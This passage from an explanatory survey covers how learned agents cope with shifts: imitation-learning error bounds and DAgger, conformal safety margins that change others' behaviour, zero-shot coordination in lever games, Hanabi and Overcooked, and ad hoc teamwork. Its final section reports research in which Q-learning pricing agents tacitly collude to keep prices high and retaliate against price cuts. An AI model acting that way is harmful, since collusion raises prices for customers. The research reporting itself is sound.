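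Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the share of steps on which its choice differs from the expert's, measured in the states the expert visits.

1. Until its first error, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. It is therefore still in the expert's states, where ε applies.
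2. The chance of at least one error in T steps is at most εT.
3. After an error, the learner may be lost for the rest of the run. This adds at most 1 per step, so at most T in total.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT². With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the chance of an error is at most 0.1 and the expected extra cost is at most 10. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be εT, or 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the first bound to 40 and the second to 0.2.

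The extra cost reaches the full 10 only if the errors come at the very start. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version in which an error is equally likely at every step. On average, about half the run then remains after the first error, and the extra cost is about 4.9. It still grows roughly with the square of T while errors are rare. Because the extra cost can't exceed T, the bound gives no information about runs of 1,000 steps or more at this error rate. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the quadratic growth does occur for some problems.

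A validation score can therefore be misleading. A learner that agrees with the expert in 99.9% of recorded moments could still leave the road in nearly a tenth of its 100-step runs.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

Recording more good driving mostly adds states that are already in the data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which records what the expert would do in the states that the learner reaches.

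1. The expert drives, and the first policy learns from the recording.
2. The learner drives, and the computer records the states it gets into.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

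In step 2, the expert's action can replace the learner's at random moments. This helps in early rounds, when a poor learner would otherwise spend much of its time in states that a better learner never reaches.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. The learner was a linear formula that turned a shrunken image of the game into a joystick position five times a second. With behaviour cloning, extra laps from the expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round. Its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, produced a policy that fell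 off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching the obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of getting over it from right beside it. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then provided the action to take in that position, and the learner eventually learned to get free.

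The benefit is smaller when the learner controls little of its next input. In a test on reading handwritten words letter by letter, only the previous guess carried over to the next step, and DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who must be available in every round and name the right action in situations they would have avoided. In the kart game, 15 laps came to about 15,000 joystick positions, or 50 minutes of driving. The Mario experiments collected 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds, which was practical because the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. DAgger also requires the learner to make mistakes during training, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a public road.

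The expert must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now its error rate in its own states. If the expert can undo any error at a total cost of 5, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps gives a bound of 0.5 instead of 10. On a cliff road, where even the expert can't recover from a wrong turn, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise finds that methods which query an expert can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the learner now has to imitate the expert in a wider range of states.

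### Setting a safety margin from past errors

A planner that moves among people or vehicles typically predicts where each will be over the next few moments and chooses a path that avoids those positions. The predictions are never exact, so the planner adds a safety margin. *Conformal prediction*, which some detectors in earlier cases also used to set their alarm thresholds, calculates this margin from past errors.

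Suppose engineers record 99 encounters and note the largest prediction error in each. They accept a 5% chance that the next encounter's error will exceed the margin. They sort the errors and take the one in position

(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the planner stays an extra 0.8 m away from each predicted position.

The next encounter will bring the total to 100 errors, and its error is equally likely to have any rank among them. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, which happens with probability 5%. In general, with K past errors and a failure allowance ε, the margin is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If that position is greater than K, no finite margin is large enough, so a 5% allowance requires at least 19 errors.

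This works for any predictor, since a poor one gets a larger margin. But the 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration data. For a single set of 99 errors, the true figure is typically within two or three percentage points of 95%. A stricter version of the method guarantees a chosen level with high confidence for the set the engineers have.

The argument depends on past and future cases being *exchangeable*, which Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, define as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. Independent encounters of the same kind are exchangeable. Successive errors within one encounter generally aren't, because a pedestrian who is hard to predict now will probably be hard to predict a moment later, so the engineers count one error per encounter. Cherenson and Panagou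 similarly use one score per mission for a team of robots. If at least four robots out of five must keep their errors within bounds, that score is the second-largest error.

Exchangeability can fail because of changes unrelated to the planner, such as the changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms that *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists. Changing the planner's margin can also break exchangeability. The 99 encounters took place while the planner used its old margin. With 0.8 m added, the planner slows down earlier and swings wider, so the people around it walk differently and the prediction errors change. The next encounter is then no longer interchangeable with the 99 used to calculate the margin. Recalculating the margin from new encounters changes the planner's behavior again.

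### Repeating the calculation until the margin settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift and look for a margin that stays correct once the planner uses it. Their planner looks ten steps ahead, with a separate margin for each step, and replans continually.

1. Start with a margin of zero.
2. Run the planner with the current margin in a few hundred encounters.
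3. Calculate a new margin q̂ from the errors in those encounters.
4. Move most of the way to it: q_new = (1 − γ) · q_old + γ · q̂, where γ is between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin hardly changes.

Each round calibrates only on new encounters, because errors recorded under the old margin are poor evidence about errors under the new one. DAgger can keep all its examples because the expert's steering for a given position remains correct no matter who is driving.

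Whether the margin settles depends on how strongly it affects the errors. Suppose a wider margin makes others swerve less, so that a planner using margin q needs a margin of 1.2 − 0.5q metres. Starting from zero and without smoothing (γ = 1), the margin goes to 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, and it approaches 0.8 m, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. If the effect is stronger, and the margin needed is 1.68 − 1.1q, then 0.8 m is still a solution, but a margin that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.69, 0.92 and 0.67, with growing swings. Smoothing with γ = 0.8 makes the swings shrink, and the margin goes from 0.9 to 0.73 to 0.85 and on towards 0.8. Smoothing wouldn't help if each increase in the margin required an even larger increase.

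Binny and Dixit prove convergence under two conditions. Let D be the distribution of everyone's paths, CP(D) the margin calculated from it, and F(q) the distribution that results when the planner uses margin q. The conditions are

|CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_CP · W(D₁, D₂)  and  W(F(q₁), F(q₂)) ≤ L_MPC · |q₁ − q₂|

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance paths must move to turn one distribution into the other. If L_CP · L_MPC is less than 1, each round shrinks the remaining discrepancy, and the iteration converges to a single stable distribution. This condition means that a 10 cm change in the margin always changes the next margin by less than 10 cm.

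Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. A margin that depends on rare large errors can jump after a small change in the errors, although Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose 95.5% of errors are 0.5 m and the rest are 3 m, which gives a margin of 0.5 m at a 5% allowance. If another 1% of errors grow to 3 m, the average error rises by only 2.5 cm, but the margin jumps to 3 m. The condition on F fails if a slightly wider margin makes the planner switch to passing a pedestrian on the other side. Binny and Dixit's justification for this condition excludes such abrupt switches.

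They tested the method on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and mostly have to cross to the far side. With two vehicles, only one used a margin, and the failure allowance was 15%. With three, all used margins, and the allowance was 10%. The single calibration used 1,000 encounters at once, while the repeated versions used 250 in each of four rounds. One repeated version also retrained the predictor each round. The table gives percentages, and "misses" are predictions that were wrong by more than the margin.

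| | Two vehicles: collisions | misses | success | Three vehicles: collisions | misses | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0 | – | 57.0 | 35.2 | – | 24.5 |
| Single calibration | 0.0 | 0.3 | 90.5 | 2.3 | 40.4 | 88.5 |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5 | 12.4 | 96.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 87.5 |
| Repeated, with retraining | 1.5 | 4.1 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 97.0 |

The single calibration produced a margin that was far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles the margin was far too narrow, and misses were four times the allowance. An engineer who knew only that the planner would cause a shift couldn't have known whether to widen or narrow the margin.

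Repeated calibration corrected most of this, but with three vehicles it succeeded no more often than the single calibration and missed slightly more often than allowed. The improvement from 88.5% to 97.0%, which accounts for the gain of "up to 9.6%" that Binny and Dixit report, came only when the predictor was also learning again, so it was partly due to better predictions.

The three-vehicle margins met the stopping rule at about the fourth round, but they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The swings were larger with less smoothing. Each vehicle was adapting to two others that were also adapting, so it faced a continuing partner shift as well as the consequences of its own changes. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the margin is stable.

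### Predictions that alter what they predict

Binny and Dixit adapted their approach from *performative prediction*, a framework by Perdomo and colleagues for models that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a traffic forecast predicts a jam on the bridge, drivers take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear. A forecast retrained on that traffic predicts a clear bridge, so drivers go back to it. A forecast is stable if it accurately predicts the traffic that results from publishing it. Similarly, a planner's margin is stable if it fits the errors that occur when the planner uses it. A stable forecast or margin is not necessarily the best one. Two robots could settle into margins that keep every prediction within bounds but are so wide that both robots creep past each other, even though narrower margins would also have been safe.

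### Keeping every round safe

Repeated calibration comes with a safety guarantee only after the margin has converged. Before that point in the two-vehicle tests, the vehicles collided in 42.5% of runs in one round, when the margin was still zero, and in 6.5% of runs in a later round. If the other agents are people, the rounds before convergence have to be run in simulation, and simulated people may not react as real people do.

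Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start from the other end, with a margin wide enough to be safe whatever the planner does, and narrow it gradually. After each round they calculate the conformal margin q and add a buffer for the shift that the next plan will cause. The buffer rests on a number κ, the most by which other people's paths can change for each metre of change in the margin. If the current margin r is at least q, the next one is

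r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25. The new margin is 1.04 m, which is q plus a buffer of 0.24 m. The buffer is that size because the margin has shrunk by 0.96 m, which can shift other people's paths by at most 0.24 m. If q is 0.8 m again in the next round, the margin falls to about 0.85 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores the avoidance. The target was for the pedestrian's whole path to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. With the buffer, the method met the target in every round, and the margin settled near 0.78 m. When they recalibrated each round without the buffer, the share of runs within the margin fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. When they calibrated only once, it fell to near zero.

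In a second test, one quadcopter flew among five others, and the shift was much weaker. None of the methods caused a collision, probably because the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid one another. The buffered margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, even though κ was 0.6 and the convergence proof requires it to be below one third. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on that proof.

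The guarantee depends on a limit to how strongly others react, and nobody knows that limit for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for estimating it from data, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. Some people may have no such limit. A pedestrian might wait at the kerb when a car approaches at one speed and cross when it approaches very slightly slower, so a tiny change in the car's plan could move the pedestrian by several metres.

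## Team-trained agents that meet strangers

Agents that learn as a team adapt to one another over millions of games, until each one's skill depends on habits that only its training partners share. Replacing a teammate is a partner shift, and it can ruin the team's performance even when every member is highly skilled.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a one-move game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

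The usual way to train a team is *self-play*, in which a learning algorithm controls all the players and improves them together. In the lever game, a self-play pair settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers, because no lever gives a higher reward, and then gets 1.0 every time. Chance during training determines which of the nine it settles on. In *cross-play*, the experimenter pairs agents from separate training runs. If each pair settled on its lever at random, two agents from different pairs would choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

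Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one the rules distinguish from the others. Two players who both reason this way earn 0.9. But self-play training discourages this choice, because an agent whose partner is sure to match loses 0.1 by making it. The problem doesn't show in the self-play score, which is a perfect 1.0. A cross-play test would reveal it before deployment, but requires a second training run.

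### Other-play

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Hu and colleagues propose *other-play*, which maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers. The program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of every training game. If both agents always pull "lever 4", each could be pulling any of the nine 1.0 levers, so they match one time in nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, because swapping it with another lever would change the payoffs. The average reward during training is therefore 0.11 for choosing a 1.0 lever and 0.9 for choosing the 0.9 lever.

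In 30 training runs, other-play agents learned to choose the 0.9 lever, and they scored 0.9 with strangers too. Hu and colleagues also argue that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and restates the problem as finding the best learning algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels for the moves.

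Other-play needs something that distinguishes one solution from the others. In the corridor where two robots meet head-on, keeping right and keeping left are mirror images, so an other-play agent would still block a stranger half the time. The designer also has to supply the list of relabellings, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these relabellings is computationally hard.

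Other-play also assumes that the stranger was trained in a similar way. An other-play agent gets no reward when paired with a self-play agent that always pulls lever 4. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) makes the same criticism of a whole group of methods, which avoid specialised conventions and so fail with partners that use them. People often use such conventions. For example, two strangers might both pull the leftmost lever because it comes first, but other-play is designed to ignore that kind of cue.

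### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand but their own. The team has to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can use a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

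A hint can carry more than its literal meaning if both players have learned the same code. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The base method was SAD, a leading self-play method at the time. The extra task in the table is predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or still unknown.

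| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. One SAD agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play shuffles the colours separately for each agent, so the agents can't give a particular colour a private meaning. They can still learn a code that treats all colours alike, and one other-play agent learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

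Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The other-play bot's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks. The gap is large, though the sample is small. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with such similar agents was a poor predictor of its results with people.

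Like other-play, *k-level reasoning* can discourage private codes. A level-0 player acts at random, and each higher level learns the best reply to the level below. This fails in the lever game. A random player is equally likely to pull any lever, so the level-1 player chooses one that pays 1.0, and every higher level copies it. Hu and colleagues also tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi without success. Cui and colleagues later made a version work there by training all the levels together. Their version gave competitive results with strangers, including a bot that imitates people, and needed no list of relabellings.

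### Sharing a kitchen with people

Human partners had already exposed the weakness of self-play in another game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

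Unfamiliar partners are a bigger problem than unfamiliar opponents, because a partner's mistakes can hurt the agent while an opponent's mistakes help it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, the agent picks a branch where it expects its partner to help it earn 8, but the partner errs and both get 1.

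Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 recordings of two people playing together in each of five kitchens. They used behaviour cloning on half of the data to train an imitation of a human player, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this imitation as its partner. They trained a second imitation on the other half and used it as the test partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves and far worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better with the test partner than the self-play agents did.

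They then tested the agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human imitation clearly beat the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

The failures resembled those in the lever game. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it stood waiting for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction during a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to give way, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with real partners than with the imitation.

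The model that imitates human players doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, but a bad one limits how much the agent trained with it improves. The agent gained less in the two kitchens where the model played poorly. Unlike people, the model also never learns during a game.

### Training with a varied population

Collecting human recordings for every task is expensive. *Fictitious co-play*, a method from 2021, produces varied partners without any.

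1. Train several self-play teams from different random seeds. They will tend to settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each at several stages of training, so that the pool includes clumsy, average and skilled partners.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent to score well with the whole pool.

The new agent can't rely on one partner's habits, and the clumsy partners prepare it for mistakes. This resembles domain randomisation for walking robots, which varies friction and load instead of partners. But the agent wouldn't learn to choose the 0.9 lever, because a pool of self-play agents contains many that favour 1.0 levers and none that has settled on the 0.9 lever. Its best reply is whichever 1.0 lever happens to be most popular in the pool.

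The pool can also lack behaviour that people show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves there, so self-play teams learn to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may make tomato soup anyway, and the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. Adding teams trained from more random seeds wouldn't help, because every self-play team learns to avoid tomatoes.

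Other methods reward variety directly. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), looks for conventions that work well in self-play but badly with the conventions already in the pool. A partner trained only to score badly with strangers could learn to sabotage them, so CoMeDi includes a safeguard against this. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

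Carroll and colleagues suggested that training in many kitchens might force agents to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners during training. It reports a test of six methods, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, with 73 people in two kitchens, in which the combined method coordinated better than the baselines.

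### Dependence on how the partners were made

An agent whose training partners all come from one generating procedure may learn the peculiarities of that procedure. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) measured this in a game where two players land a spacecraft together. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

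The training partners have human-like limits. Each has a reaction delay averaging 140 to 190 milliseconds, needs a short time to recover between actions, and misses small changes in speed and tilt. In a pilot with 20 people, these partners played more like humans than unconstrained agents did, but they were still easy to tell apart from humans.

Simmons and colleagues compared this method with three others, using 45 training partners for each of the population methods. Fictitious co-play used agents from 15 training runs, each saved at three skill levels. Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of agents together and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. In the last method, two agents learn together. The table shows each agent's average return with new partners produced by its own training method and with new partners produced by the other three.

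| Training method | Same procedure | Other procedures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

The last change could be due to chance. The others are weaker evidence for training with human-like partners than they look, because those partners were the hardest for every agent to work with. An agent that trained with them therefore finds most other partners easier than its training partners, while the other agents find the human-like partners harder than theirs. Excluding the human-like partners from the comparison shrinks the loss from 47.6 points to about 22 for fictitious co-play, and from 34.9 to about 10 for PBT.

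A fairer test compares two agents on partners that neither agent's training procedure produced. Simmons and colleagues did this and found no clear difference between their agent and those trained with PBT or fictitious co-play. Testing an agent with new partners from the same procedure as its training partners therefore overstates how well it will do with strangers. These results don't yet show which agent works best with people, which Simmons and colleagues plan to test with 100 participants.

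### Inferring the partner's type

An agent that observes its partner's first moves can adapt instead of playing one policy with everybody. This is part of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything in advance.

In the simplest version, the designer gives the agent a list of partner types, a model of how each type acts, and a good policy for working with each. The agent then updates its belief about the type with Bayes' rule. Suppose type A mostly cooks and type B mostly serves, and they are equally likely at the start. Type A goes for an onion on 80% of its moves and type B on 30%. After the partner has gone for an onion three times in a row, the probability of A is

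0.5 × 0.8³ / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) ≈ 0.95.

The agent can choose a policy after three moves, without retraining. But Bayes' rule compares only the types on the list. Suppose the partner is neither A nor B and just piles onions on a counter, going for an onion every time. The agent's belief that the partner is A is then certain to reach 95% after three moves. With a genuine A, this would happen only 51% of the time, because A sometimes does something else.

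The moves don't have to fit type A well. If the agent sees three unusual moves, each with probability 0.08 under A and 0.03 under B, the ratio and the 95% are the same, even though those three moves together had a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 under A.

One remedy is to add a third type, "none of these", which takes each of the game's six actions with equal probability. If all three types start out equally likely, the unusual moves now give A a probability of 10% and "none of these" 90%. With the three ordinary onion moves, A still gets 94%, so the extra type does little harm. It doesn't help detect the partner who piles up onions, though, because those moves fit A far better than they fit random play. The agent could notice that the partner is too regular, but it would take 14 onion moves in a row for their probability under A to fall below 5%, so checking whether any onions reach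 the pot would be quicker.

### Whether modelling the partner helps

A fixed list of partner types is hard to write for a complex game. Newer methods instead learn a compressed description of the partner from the history of play and feed it to the policy, much as Rapid Motor Adaptation does for the ground a robot walks on.

*JaxAHT* (2026) compares two such methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its test partners include hand-written programs, agents trained with several methods and, in some games, imitations of people. A low team score might only mean that the partner is weak, so the benchmark divides each score by an estimate of the best that anyone could achieve with that partner. For example, a score of 40 counts as 0.8 if the estimated best is 50.

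MeLIBA, which models its partner, did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the Overcooked kitchens. Partner modelling made little difference in a food-gathering game and clearly hurt performance in a small version of Hanabi. The suggested reason is that partners in a kitchen take on distinct roles, so the best response to a cook differs sharply from the best response to a server. In the other games, a network with memory may learn what it needs about the partner anyway, and the extra modelling task may interfere with that learning.

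The benchmark also compares ways of producing training partners, after tuning each method with the same number of training steps. Fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and a newer method called ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. Fictitious co-play did surprisingly well, given that several later methods were meant to fix its weaknesses. Newer methods may have looked better in earlier comparisons because they were tuned more carefully.

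Small differences on the benchmark are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some agents scored higher with a partner than the estimated best possible score, so the researchers had to raise the estimates during the study. Second, some test partners come from CoMeDi and ordinary self-play, which also supplied training partners for two of the strongest methods. If the dependence that Simmons and colleagues describe applies here, those methods had an advantage.

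### Learning from the history of play

A more ambitious approach is *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a sequence model with fixed weights reads its recent experience and should improve as that experience grows. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OvercookedV2, a version of the game Overcooked that limits what each player can see, changes the recipe after each delivery and penalises wrong dishes. Critics had argued that the original game does not separate skill at coordinating with a partner from skill at coping with unfamiliar situations.

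Jing and colleagues trained the models on recordings of agents working with 80 learned partners. The AD method imitates how an agent improves over many games, DPT predicts an expert's action from earlier experience, and AMAGO learns directly from rewards. The test partners were four kinds of hand-written programs, ranging from nearly helpless to able to make soup alone. The table gives average returns.

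| | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

None of the methods clearly beat random moves, and in new kitchens all three did worse on average. Random moves can score above zero because the most capable partners do the work themselves. In one familiar kitchen, such a partner earned 38.8 points beside a random agent and 40 beside a trained one. In another kitchen, with the least capable partner, AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4, while random moves averaged 0.

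Returns stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner, which is the clearest sign of failure. Larger models gave modest gains, and telling the models which actions the partner took had mixed effects. Extending the history from 250 to 2,000 steps brought no consistent improvement.

The walking robots adapted much better, but their test conditions were often close to those in training. Jing and colleagues deliberately trained with one kind of partner and tested with a very different kind. Their result is strong evidence against expecting agents to adapt to every unfamiliar partner, but weaker evidence about partners that resemble those in training. They also kept each partner's policy fixed, and partners whose policies change would probably be even harder to adapt to.

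### New partners, new places and changing teams

Outside the laboratory, a robot may face new teammates in a new place while its team grows or shrinks. Li, Xue and colleagues studied all three changes in a pursuit task in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026). Three robots, either drones or four-legged machines, chase two others that move twice as fast, so the pursuers have to work together to corner them.

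The training method HOLA estimates how much each agent in a training pool contributes to teams of different sizes, then picks poor contributors more often as training partners. With a fixed team and two unfamiliar teammates, HOLA succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 72% for fictitious co-play and at most 40% for two methods that trained with fixed teams.

When the obstacles were also in new places, HOLA's success rate fell to 44%, and collisions occurred in 55% of runs. PBT succeeded in 43%, a difference of two runs out of 150 per method. HOLA's advantage with unfamiliar teammates therefore nearly disappeared when the layout changed too, and testing either change alone would have made HOLA look much better.

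Li and colleagues also let teammates join or leave during a run. In these runs, HOLA's drones captured about 73% of their targets in a familiar layout with one obstacle and about 85% in unfamiliar layouts with three. The new layouts were easier because the extra obstacles helped the drones corner their targets. The corresponding rates for its four-legged robots were 57% and 63%. HOLA had the highest capture rate in every condition, but its four-legged robots collided in at least a third of runs.

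### When a teammate changes midway

A robot that joins or leaves a team changes what nearby teammates can observe. Teammates have a harder time noticing a replacement that looks the same as its predecessor, or a software update to a familiar partner. Li and colleagues measure how well a changing team performs, but not how quickly its members detect a change.

The example with types A and B shows why ordinary inference is slow to recognise a change of partner, and slower the longer the agent has worked with the previous one. Each onion move multiplies the odds in favour of A by 8/3, and each other move multiplies them by 2/7. On average, the natural log of these odds rises by about 0.53 per move with a partner of type A and falls by about 0.58 with one of type B. If B replaces A after 20 moves, the agent needs about 18 more moves to return to even odds. If B replaces A after 100 moves, it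 needs about 92.

The CUSUM alarm used for simulated machines avoids this delay. With a running total of the evidence for B over A and a threshold of 5, it detects the replacement in about nine or ten moves, however long A was there. The bound on false alarms is the same as for the machines. After an alarm, the agent can return to equal odds and infer the type again.

But like the original inference, the alarm can fail when the newcomer is neither A nor B. If such a newcomer goes for onions on 70% of moves, the total still tends to fall, and only a chance run of other moves will set off the alarm. The agent could instead watch for any drop in how well A's model predicts the partner, which covers more kinds of newcomer but takes longer to detect each one.

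Human partners make it harder to decide what should count as a change, because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen used by Carroll and colleagues, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the counter even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. A detector that compared their later moves with their earlier ones could mistake the same person for a new partner. If the agent then switched to a different policy, it would lose the cooperation that the person had just worked out.

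## Pricing agents in a market with unfamiliar rivals

Agents that coordinate only with their training partners make poor teammates for strangers. Among competing sellers, the same weakness can benefit customers. Two shops with similar goods would earn the most combined if both charged high prices, but each can win sales from the other by charging slightly less, which holds prices down. Sellers *collude* when they avoid this competition and keep prices high. They can do so tacitly, without an agreement, whereas competition law typically targets explicit agreements.

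Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learned agents would collude on their own. They simulated two firms whose products cost 1 to make. In each round, the firms simultaneously chose from 15 prices, and the cheaper firm sold more. The competitive price, at which each firm earns the most it can in that round given the other's price, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, was about 1.93.

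Each firm sets its price by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table estimating the total future reward from each action in each situation. Here the reward is the firm's profit, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 225 situations. After each round, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The agents can't communicate. They choose prices at random at first, and do so less often as training continues.

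Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per firm after training, π_N the profit at the competitive price and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. The measure is 0 at competition and 1 at monopoly. In this market π_N is about 0.223 and π_M about 0.337, so firms that earn 0.320 per round have a profit gain of 0.85.

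That was the average in the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, the profit gain ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Training typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and sometimes millions.

### The response to a price cut

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. After training, Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the other agent cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues call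 the response a punishment and conclude that it sustains the high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern in 1,024 pairs of agents but doubt the interpretation. When they forced an agent to *raise* its price, its rival also cut its own price, in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations leads back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. They also calculated the most profitable plan against each agent's fixed policy, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the policy that the rival had learned. (The figure was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment.)

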